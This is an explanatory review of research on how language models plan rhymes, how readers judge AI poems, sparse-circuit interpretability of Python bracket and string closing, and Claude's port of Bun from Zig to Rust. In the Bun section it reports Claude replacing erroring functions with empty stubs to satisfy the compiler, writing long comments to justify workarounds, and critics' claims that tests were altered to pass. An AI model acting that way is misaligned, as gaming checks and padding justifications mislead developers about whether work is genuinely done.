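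For these reasons, Jacopin's patching experiment is better evidence than his steering. It copies everything at the line break, so it doesn't depend on finding the right features or the right strength. He ran it only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B, the other model he considered, rhymed too rarely on the poems the test needs. Still, Ma and Rui got the same negative result by patching other small models. Jacopin describes the line-break plan as "not recovered" in his models rather than refuted.

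He also raises a problem with comparing models by steering alone. Maar and colleagues multiplied every vector by 1.5, but the vectors differ greatly in length, from about 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in a small Gemma model, so the same multiplier may push one model much harder than another. Patching has no such setting, and in the model families that both studies covered, its results support Maar and colleagues' finding that the line break matters in few models.

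The findings conflict most clearly on backward planning in Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen found little of it, while Maar and colleagues found some in every model they tested. The test designs may explain this. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished each line. Strong enough steering could produce that rhyme from almost any line, which would hide a difference between the lines. Maar and colleagues did not steer the model at that stage.

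When Hanna and Ameisen also turned it off, the model nearly always returned to the original rhyme from the original lines, but did so only about 60% of the time from the new ones. This may be because the new lines suited the old rhyme less well. It is hard to be sure, because they used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully, which inflates the score for the original lines.

Much of the rest comes down to what each study counts as planning. The answer changes a lot with the standard:

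| Standard | Models that meet it |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the rhyme at the line break | The largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and every smaller Gemma-3 |
| Changing the line break strongly redirects the ending | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B, Gemma3 27B |
| Words before the rhyme make it more likely | All 23 models of Maar and colleagues, though Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it in Qwen-3 |
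| A particular word, present before the line begins, shapes the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku, in some poems |

### What remains supported

The evidence that a model plans a whole line towards a chosen word comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is fairly strong for the poems in which researchers found the relevant features, because changing those features altered both the last word and the words leading up to it. Nobody has reproduced the full result in an open model. Gemma3 27B comes closest, since steering it at the line break changes the rhyme and also produces lines that lead up to the new one. It seems to represent mainly a sound at that point, and the evidence that it represents a particular word is weaker.

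Most of the other open models appear to use the end of the first line when they produce the rhyme, and to adjust the few words before the rhyme. Many of them probably don't purely improvise, which would mean that nothing before the last word takes account of the rhyme. A capable model probably doesn't have to choose its rhyme before it begins the line either, since Llama-3.1-70B can complete couplets without using the line break at all.

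Jacopin wants to know the smallest model in which the whole rabbit result holds, including features for particular words at the line break. Patching could narrow the search, because it works on any open model that fits on the available hardware. All five studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so how often the larger models of 2026 plan their lines is still unknown.

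## Whole poems and the readers who judge them

A model that can rhyme may still write a poor poem. To assess whole poems by models, researchers have mostly mixed them with poems by people and shown them to readers without saying which are which. The results often combine three separate questions: whether readers can tell who wrote a poem, which poem they prefer, and whether the poem is original. For example, a reader can misidentify a poem's author but correctly judge the poem to be dull.

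### The 2024 experiments

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known experiments in 2024. They chose five fairly short and not very famous poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis explains in his critique of their work, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

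In one experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by a named poet and five chatbot imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right about 46% of the time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*. In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told a third of them that a chatbot had written the poems, told another third that people had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote them. That last group rated the chatbot's poems higher on average than the human ones.

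Most participants knew little about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they had to recognise. But the more experienced readers did no better.

### Telling who wrote a poem

Three later studies used newer models and other languages. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, cut Czech poems off at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 for the next stanza, and compared it with the poet's own. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, tested haiku, a Japanese form with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 sound units and a word that indicates the season. The human haiku had all won prizes. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, coached GPT-4 in Hebrew for seven months in the style of a poetry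 workshop, then compared its poems with those of established poets.

| Study | Readers | Model-written poems | How the researchers chose them | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marklová and colleagues | 126 Czech speakers, mainly students and acquaintances | 16 stanzas by GPT-4.5 | No selection or editing | 45.8% |
| Oddi and colleagues | 144 students in Japan, 24 for each model | 12 haiku from each of six models | Only haiku that met the formal rules | 49.3% for GPT-5, 50.3% for Gemini 2.5, up to 67.0% for a Japanese version of LLaMA-2 |
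| Tohar and colleagues | 50 humanities students and graduates | 18 Hebrew poems by GPT-4 | Picked from 30, for variety | 51.0% |

Readers were right about the contemporary Czech poems only 40.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 36.7% to 43.8%), which is reliably below the 50% expected from guessing. They must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of stanza and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Something similar seems to have happened in 2024, when the poem that people most often mistook for a chatbot's was T.S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". One reader complained that it didn't make sense and didn't come from someone with feelings.

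Davis showed that the AI poems differed from the human ones in ways those readers had missed. One of ChatGPT's 50 imitations was a passage copied from Chaucer. Of the other 49, all but two were in a regular metre that alternates stressed and unstressed syllables, and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, even when the poet was Whitman or Ginsberg. Davis proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right for about 88% of the model's poems and 88% of the human ones. Davis wrote it after looking at the poems, which inflates those figures, but it also correctly classified about 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology as human. Porter and Machery's title calls AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry, though Davis's rule usually distinguishes the poems that their readers could not.

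The haiku results depend on how Oddi and colleagues selected the poems. They kept generating haiku until each model had three for every season with the right number of sound units and a suitable season word, so readers saw none of the failed attempts. Each model's score comes from only 288 guesses, which leaves a margin of error of at least six percentage points for GPT-5. Some haiku fooled nearly everyone and others almost nobody, so an average close to 50% doesn't mean that every poem was hard to judge.

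Tohar and colleagues recruited the readers for what they call an expert evaluation through an online survey panel, and a humanities degree doesn't make someone a judge of poetry. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people with knowledge of English poetry recognised 45% of the model's poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The paper also gives an 83% error rate for human poems, which is hard to reconcile with the 42.5%, so its results deserve caution. In the Czech and Japanese studies, experience with poetry made little or no difference, but very few of the Czech readers were professionals. Whether critics and poets could do better is mostly untested.

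### Which poem readers prefer

The Czech readers, like those of 2024, preferred the model's work. They rated how much they liked the stanzas on a five-point scale starting at 0, and GPT-4.5's stanzas averaged 2.0 while the poets' averaged 1.4. In the earlier studies of GPT-2 that Marklová and colleagues review, readers generally rated human poems higher.

Porter and Machery think people preferred ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand. Davis agrees, although he considers the human poems incomparably better. He adds that the researchers chose difficult poets, and that readers might have liked Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker better than Eliot or Sylvia Plath. The preference result is also based on only five poems by ChatGPT.

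The Czech study's design may have favoured the model in a similar way. Readers judged each stanza separately and rated the contemporary poets 1.6 for making sense, against 2.5 for GPT-4.5. Removing the context probably hurts a stanza from the middle of a difficult poem more than one from a simpler poem.

Readers' beliefs about the author matter even more. The Czech readers rated stanzas 2.3 on average when they attributed them to a person and 1.0 when they attributed them to AI. We can't tell from this alone whether the belief lowered the rating or a poor stanza made readers suspect AI. But in the 2024 study, the researchers chose what to tell readers about the author, and those who thought the poems were human rated them higher whoever had written them. So the belief does affect the rating, at least in part.

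Oddi and colleagues found that readers' ratings of qualities such as fluency and likeability reveal little about the real author. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on these ratings reached 0.79 for whether a reader would say "human", but only 0.505 for whether the reader would be right.

### Whether the poem is original

Several of these studies asked readers to rate originality, or something close to it, but readers can judge only whether a poem seems new to them. One of ChatGPT's imitations of Emily Dickinson begins with the entire first stanza of her "Hope is the thing with feathers". A reader who didn't know the poem could have credited ChatGPT with Dickinson's metaphor.

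Repetition in a model's poems is also hard to notice when you read only a few of them. All five of ChatGPT's imitations of Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape". Tohar and colleagues deliberately left near-duplicates out of their test, so their readers saw a more varied set of poems than the model had produced with their coaching.

Readers don't agree much about originality. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, they gave exactly the same rating only about 22% of the time. The Czech readers found GPT-4.5's stanzas about as imaginative as the human ones, and more imaginative when the poem was contemporary. But one of those contemporary poems, Marie Iljašenko's "The Jellyfish Museum", describes in free verse two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of glowing jellyfish. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme, with time stopping as the speaker looks into someone's eyes. Marklová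 and colleagues reasonably compare this to clichéd romantic poetry.

To establish that a poem is original, someone would have to compare it with the model's training text and its other poems, then decide whether the differences are any good. The last step needs a judge who knows a lot of poetry, and a model is a doubtful substitute. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared the scores that human experts and language models gave to 150 model-written poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 for relevance to the theme), and the models failed to penalise serious faults of prosody (the rules of sound and rhythm) that the experts caught.

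### Two poems from one prompt

Keith Holyoak, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a published poet, compared one of his own poems with one by GPT-5 in *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025). In May 2025 he watched a television version of *The Leopard*, in which a dying Sicilian prince says he must search the ashes of his mistakes for "a few golden specks of happiness". A fire had recently destroyed Holyoak's house, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of his town. Over three and a half months he wrote "The Sifter", an 18-line poem about ageing and memory. It alternates two formal, rhymed stanzas with two short fragments in plain language, one about sea grass and one about a newborn's eyes.

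The next day he gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for an 18-line poem inspired by them. It wrote one in under a minute. The poem has four rhymed four-line stanzas and a closing couplet. In it, a single speaker reflects on regret and hope.

Holyoak showed both poems, unlabelled, to a senior poet who is also an editor and critic, and to an award-winning youth poet laureate. Both poets correctly picked out GPT-5's poem and preferred Holyoak's. The younger poet found GPT-5's poem unoriginal and bland, while the senior one compared it to "a closed system of platitudes". Both noticed that Holyoak's poem had more variety in its stanzas. Holyoak thinks GPT-5's poem has no literary merit, but he calls it remarkable that a model can write coherent verse in metre and rhyme.

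The judges' correct guesses about a single pair of poems don't prove much, since two people tossing coins would both be right one time in four. Their reasons are more useful because anyone can check them against the poems. GPT-5's poem does have one voice and one conventional form, and it contains few things that a person could see or touch. The comparison shows that a capable model, given a good prompt, can produce a fluent poem that two experts find empty.

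The pair of poems can't show how often this happens. GPT-5 wrote one draft from a brief request, while Holyoak worked for months on a prompt that had already moved him. GPT-5 might have written a better poem on another try, after criticism, or if asked for a less conventional form. The pair also doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with people in general. The senior judge remarked that a person could easily have written GPT-5's poem.

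Holyoak also argues that art has to come from an authentic human process. He compares art to a footprint, which is a fake if no foot made it. On that view, even a superb poem by a model would be a fake, so a blind comparison could not test his claim.

### What an explanation of a poem would have to include

Holyoak's description of how he wrote "The Sifter" relies on introspection, so it doesn't explain the mechanism in his brain, but it lists many of the decisions that go into a poem. Rhyme is only one of them, and even for rhyme, he assumes that GPT-5 plans at the line break as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, though most open models don't.

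To write in metre, a model must track its position in the line and pick words whose stresses fall in the right places. ChatGPT could do this in English, but Tohar and colleagues failed to teach GPT-4 consistent metre or rhyme in Hebrew. They think this is probably because a model predicts the next word, while rhyme requires planning ahead. This is unconvincing as a general explanation, because other models that predict the next word do rhyme, and some of them plan. A mechanistic explanation of metre might identify a running count of beats inside the model. If researchers then changed that count from three to two, the model should make the line one beat longer.

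An explanation would also have to cover how the model chooses an image and how it uses that image later. In GPT-5's second stanza, mistakes drift away like ashes, but in the fourth the speaker looks for light in the ashes. From the text alone, GPT-5 could be representing the ashes as something that persists through the poem, or only drawing on a general association between ashes and loss each time.

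In the rabbit couplet, researchers traced part of a comparison by finding that features for "rabbit" helped produce the word "like". The need for a rhyme came first and the image followed, which can happen to people too. Holyoak found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and it led him to "last year's first snowflake", although it never snows where he lives. So we may not be able to explain a poem's images separately from its rhymes.

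A model's choice of subject is harder to study when the prompt supplies the subject. GPT-5 still selected from Holyoak's request, using the prince's words and leaving out the leopard and Netflix. Tohar and colleagues left the subject open and asked their coached model only for a number of poems. In its published collection, words for voice, silence and sound appear more often than words from any other group they counted. This might come from GPT-4's training or from the seven months of coaching. Giving the same request to an uncoached copy would help to separate the two.

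Finally, a poem has to end. Holyoak stopped after two fragments because he had said all he had to say in his formal stanzas. GPT-5 had to write 18 lines, which isn't a multiple of four, so it added a couplet to its four-line stanzas. When nobody specifies a length, a model ends its answer by producing a special token, and an explanation would show what in the poem makes that token probable. Qwen-3's features for the approaching end of a line are a small start, but recognising the approaching end of a poem is much harder.

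## Closing strings and brackets in Python

Computer code has endings too, and they are easier to study than a poem's ending because each has a right answer. In Python, a piece of text (called a string) can open with a single or a double quotation mark, but it must close with the same kind. So `print("hello")` works and `print("hello')` gives an error. A list of values goes in square brackets, and if its last item is itself a list, the code must end with two closing brackets.

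In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI explained how small language models make these choices, in one case down to the individual weights (the parameters that connect one component to another). They trained new models for this purpose, with so few connections that a person could hope to follow them.

### Training a model with few connections

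In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues, who call these numbers channels, removed most connections by holding their weights at exactly zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels, so training tends to give the concept its own channel.

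Training starts with all the weights free to change. After each step of gradient descent, the program keeps only the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over roughly the first half of training. The models learned only from Python code generated by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

The team then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quote. In another, it has to continue a loop with `in` if the loop began with `for`, or with a colon if it began with `while`.

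For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes connected by edges. A node is a neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A separate round of training set an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on.

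Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer carried information about the prompt. The remaining nodes usually had to perform the task with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's vocabulary has a single token for an opening parenthesis and a double quote, `("`, and another for an opening parenthesis and a single quote, `('`. The embedding marks these in two different channels. Two neurons in the first layer then convert the marks into two signals. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

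An attention head in a much later layer copies the quote type to the end of the string. It uses the detector signal as its key and the type signal as its value. The query at the last token is positive and hardly varies, so the head attends strongly to the earlier token with a high key, which is the opening quote.

Suppose, for illustration, that the opening quote gets a score of 8 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0. The head's weight on the quote is then

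$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+20}\approx 0.993$$

If the type signal is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for everything else, the head outputs about +0.99 for a string opened with a double quote and about −0.99 for one opened with a single quote. The words inside the string make almost no difference to this output. The model turns a positive output into a high probability for `")` and a negative one into a high probability for `')`.

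This account simplifies the model by treating the query as a constant. Gao and colleagues tested this simplification by fixing the query at one value over all their training data, and the model's overall prediction error barely changed. They also looked at the head's output channel in ordinary code, where it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked that example because it was so clean, and some other nodes in their circuits respond to several things.

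The circuit's two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team is therefore optimistic that someone could have found this mechanism by following the connections, without starting from a particular task.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

To determine how deeply nested a list is, the model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets. This is simpler but less reliable than keeping a count, as a programmer probably would, by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.

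The embedding of `[` writes to three channels, and an attention head in an early layer combines them into one value that is high at an opening bracket. This head's queries are almost zero, so every token gets nearly the same score and therefore the same weight. If the value $v_j$ is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 at any other token, a text of $n$ tokens with $b$ opening brackets gives

$$\text{output}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j=\frac{b}{n}$$

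A second head compares this average with a threshold. It has an attention sink, a fixed score $s$ that competes with the scores of the real tokens but contributes nothing to the output. If the average produces a score $x$ for one real token, that token's weight is $e^x/(e^x+e^s)$. The weight is close to 0 when $x$ is well below $s$ and close to 1 when $x$ is well above $s$.

For example, let $x$ be 100 times the average and let $s$ be 15, which puts the threshold at an average of 0.15. An average of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.007, and an average of 0.2 gives about 0.993. When the weight is high, the head raises the probability of `]]`.

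| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | `]`, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | `]`, wrong |

The two brackets in the long list are still open, but 98 other tokens have diluted them. If this is how the model works, it should close long nested lists with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested the model with nothing switched off on lists of up to about 70 elements, and it failed in this way. As the lists got longer, the channel that holds the average weakened, and the probability of the correct answer fell with it.

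The mechanism also suggests how to cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list. Python ignores comments, but the extra bracket raised the average, and the model closed the list with `]]`.

This is about as good a test as a mechanistic explanation can get, because the team used what they knew about a few components to predict mistakes on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit, and the model made those mistakes. Similarly capable models with all their connections also failed on long lists. That suggests that ordinary small models take an average too, but the team didn't trace the circuit in those models, and they could do worse on long lists for other reasons.

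The explanation for brackets is less complete than the one for strings. The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but to produce it the researchers removed some components by hand and strengthened others to compensate. One removed part was in the next layer, where another head does nearly the same averaging and amplifies the result. The full version includes 11 more attention channels and 48 more neurons, with 1,217 edges between them. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to find without a task to guide the search. They are "reasonably confident" of how it works, which is less confident than they are about the string circuit.

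### Remembering whether a variable is a set or a string

The third circuit deals with a variable, a name that stands for a value. A program might contain the line `current = set()`, which makes `current` an empty set, or `current = ""`, which makes it an empty string. Several lines later the name appears again, and the model has to predict what follows it. Programmers add to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`, so the correct prediction depends on the variable's type.

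When the model reaches the later `current`, it can look for earlier occurrences of that name, but the type it needs is in a different token, `set()`. The model seems to solve this in two steps. While it is processing the original line, one attention head copies the name `current` into the stream at `set()`. Later, a second head uses that copied name to find the `set()` token and copies the type from there to the end of the text.

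Gao and colleagues believe this is the algorithm, but their diagram of it is only rough. The circuit uses several channels for each step, and the researchers don't give each channel a separate meaning. In the version they studied, the variable always has the same name, so the explanation doesn't show how the model would handle an arbitrary name. A real program may have dozens of variables whose values keep changing, which are much harder to track. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, calls explanations of this kind partial but still predictive of what the model does.

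Activation patching can miss part of a circuit. In a related task, the name varies between pairs of prompts, but the two prompts in a pair differ only in the type. Copying activations from one prompt to the other leaves the name unchanged, so researchers will miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Freezing nodes at their averages removes the name as well as the type. In the team's early experiments, patching gave better scores but produced circuits that were less satisfying as explanations.

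### Are these the circuits the model uses?

To show that a circuit is sufficient for the task, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside it, and the circuit could still do the task. To show that it is also necessary, they froze only the circuit's nodes, and performance became much worse.

The team also compared circuit sizes in a sparse model and an ordinary (dense) one that predicted Python code about equally well. At the same level of error, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. The researchers interpreted only three of the circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day.

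A small circuit can do a task without being the part of the model that normally does it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But he also gave the pruning method a nonsense task: continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. No model would have learned to do this, yet the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, which continues with "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

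Another of Drori's tests showed, more worryingly, that pruned circuits can do a task well by a method the model doesn't use. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to Leo, the first person named. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. When he tried sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

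Drori also found nodes that meant one thing in the full model and another in the pruned one. A reader commenting on Drori's post explains this by saying that a method that can switch off many nodes can choose ones whose effects cancel out in just the way that produces the right answer. The reader suggests letting an adversary choose which of the unwanted nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it still works under the worst choice.

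These results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much bigger ones. He blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether training sparse models is a good idea. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which a circuit must still work when any supposedly irrelevant node is given the value it had on some other text. An average is a single moderate value, so a circuit passes more easily when nodes are replaced with their averages.

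The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than its untidiness would suggest. Drori's bad circuits made wrong predictions about a new kind of sentence, while OpenAI's account of the bracket circuit made correct predictions, which the researchers confirmed in the full model. The string circuit is much neater, but the evidence for it depends more on pruning, along with the checks on its query and output channel.

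Even if all three circuits are right, they explain very little of what the models do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short Python function describing those places. To test the description, they ran the model on new text and restored the weight only in the places the function identified. If the description was right, this recovered most of the lost accuracy, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered little.

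About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed this test reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity therefore seems to help a lot, although the models also differed in their training data. The other 85% may still have explanations that are too long for a short function. Passing the test shows only when a weight matters and doesn't fully explain what it does.

### The cost of sparse models

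Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of the hardware. The chips that run language models are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a chip has to multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or handle the weights one by one. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks and about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

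If more of a model's weights are zero and the total number stays the same, its circuits get smaller and easier to understand, but it predicts code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its circuits and its predictions. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the team hasn't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. Leo Gao, who led the project, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he puts up with the method's "terrible cost" because the circuits are so clean.

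Limiting the number of active neurons may take less compute than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat", and 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of that word's probability. One of them responds to a character's hunger. Forcing its activation strongly negative made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

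They traced 15 more predictions, and the typical circuit had about 12 neurons. Each circuit explains a single prediction, whereas OpenAI's explain how a model does a whole task. Their measurements suggest that making a model only two or three times wider can make up for having far fewer active neurons, but they have tried this only in very small models.

### Bridges to ordinary models

OpenAI's researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took an existing four-layer dense model and trained a four-layer sparse model, along with bridges that translate the activations at each stage of one model into those of the other. During training, they ran hybrids that started in one model and finished in the other, and adjusted the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids predicted much the same tokens as the dense model.

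If the translation is good, researchers can find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and use it to control the dense one. The team gave the models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they changed the quote-type channel to match its value for a single quote, translated that change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model. The dense model then became far more likely to close the string with a single quote.

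They did the same with a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as `if` and `while`, which must end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, where none belongs, but the effect was weaker.

This shows that the dense model has a signal similar to the sparse model's and that changing it affects the output, but not that the dense model computes the signal in the same way or uses an attention head with the same key and value. The team calls the results preliminary. Encouragingly, sparse and dense models find the same tokens hard to predict, about as consistently as two dense models that differ only in their random starting values. However, the sparse and dense models may make similar mistakes for different reasons.

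Other researchers are trying to make existing models easier to trace without training a sparse partner. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to remove most of a model's attention connections after training while keeping its prediction error the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features extracted with sparse autoencoders. If that holds widely, tracing a circuit in a dense model may not require a second network.

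For the largest models, Gao and colleagues propose using a sparse model with bridges to explain only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request. This would take much less computation than explaining everything the large model can do. Nobody has yet shown that the bridges work for anything so complicated.

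## Large programs written by models

A model chooses a closing bracket in one step, but it may need millions of steps to write a large program. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, the JavaScript tool he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

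Sumner has a stake in the story. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the port with a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. But Bun's code is public, so outsiders have been able to check much of what he says.

He wanted to change languages because of memory bugs. A program takes memory from the computer while it runs and has to give it back. If it doesn't, its memory use keeps growing, which is called a leak. If it gives memory back too early, or twice, it may crash. Zig programmers write this clean-up themselves. Rust does much of it automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects many of the mistakes.

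### How the port worked

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Gergely describes in *The Pulse* as 600 lines long. Other copies of Claude then went through the program's data and proposed how long each piece should stay in memory. Sumner read the results, tried the process on three files, and then started it on all 1,448.

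The work ran through about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote some code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

One fault they caught involved a pipe, a channel that carries data between programs. Bun passes the pipe to a library, which closes it a moment later and then runs a function that frees its memory. The new Rust code compiled and looked reasonable, but Rust would have automatically freed the memory at the end of the block of code that passed the pipe, before the library had finished with it. The function would then have freed it again. The fix was to turn off Rust's automatic clean-up at that point.

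When Claude had translated every file, no part of the program worked. After some reorganisation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which a workflow saved to a file and divided among the 64 copies of Claude. Once the program compiled, other workflows ran the tests, collected the failures and gave each one to a copy to fix. In two days, the number of failing test files on the project's servers fell from 972 to 23.

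Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude were undoing one another's work with commands that affected all the files at once. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which the compiler accepted. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

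### What the tests checked

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.39 million checks. Sumner added the port to Bun's main code on 14 May, after the tests had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

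He says that the port skipped or deleted no tests. Critics complained that it altered some so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Both claims could be true. A change might be a fair correction or might make the test easier to pass, and you would have to check each one to know which.

Sumner does not claim to have read all of the roughly one million lines that the port added. He compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side and checked that the copies of Claude reviewing the code were catching the differences. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks this was not enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why anyone should trust a test suite to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many in the Zig code.

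Kelley isn't neutral, since he had long considered Bun an embarrassment to Zig, but the question is a good one. The tests are stronger evidence that a translation is correct than he acknowledges, because the port was supposed to keep Bun's behaviour the same and the tests record that behaviour in great detail. They are much weaker evidence about anything nobody had thought to test, including the kind of memory bug they had missed before.

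Sumner's own list of mistakes bears this out. The port caused 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and then broke, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one, in simplified form:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check its position. In Zig, the code in brackets always runs, but Rust removes the entire line from the version users receive because `debug_assert!` is only for checks during development. That version therefore never added the file to the list. As a result, a feature that updates a web page as its developer edits it stopped working for some projects, though it still worked in development builds.

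In another case, the port set the size of a block of storage to 64, where the original code had used 2,048. The 64 was a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. It stayed in the code, and the number of long file names that Bun could keep fell from about 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more than that, but presumably no test did. In a third mistake, harmless but odd, one command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

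### Trying again until the tests pass

Some arithmetic shows how much a loop of this kind depends on its tests. Suppose that each fix a model attempts is right with probability $p$. A right fix always passes the tests, and a wrong one passes with probability $f$. The model keeps trying until a fix passes. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted fixes that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

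The table gives this share for some made-up values.

| | Tests pass 2% of wrong fixes | Tests pass 20% of wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Half of attempts are right | 98% | 83% |
| One attempt in ten is right | 85% | 36% |

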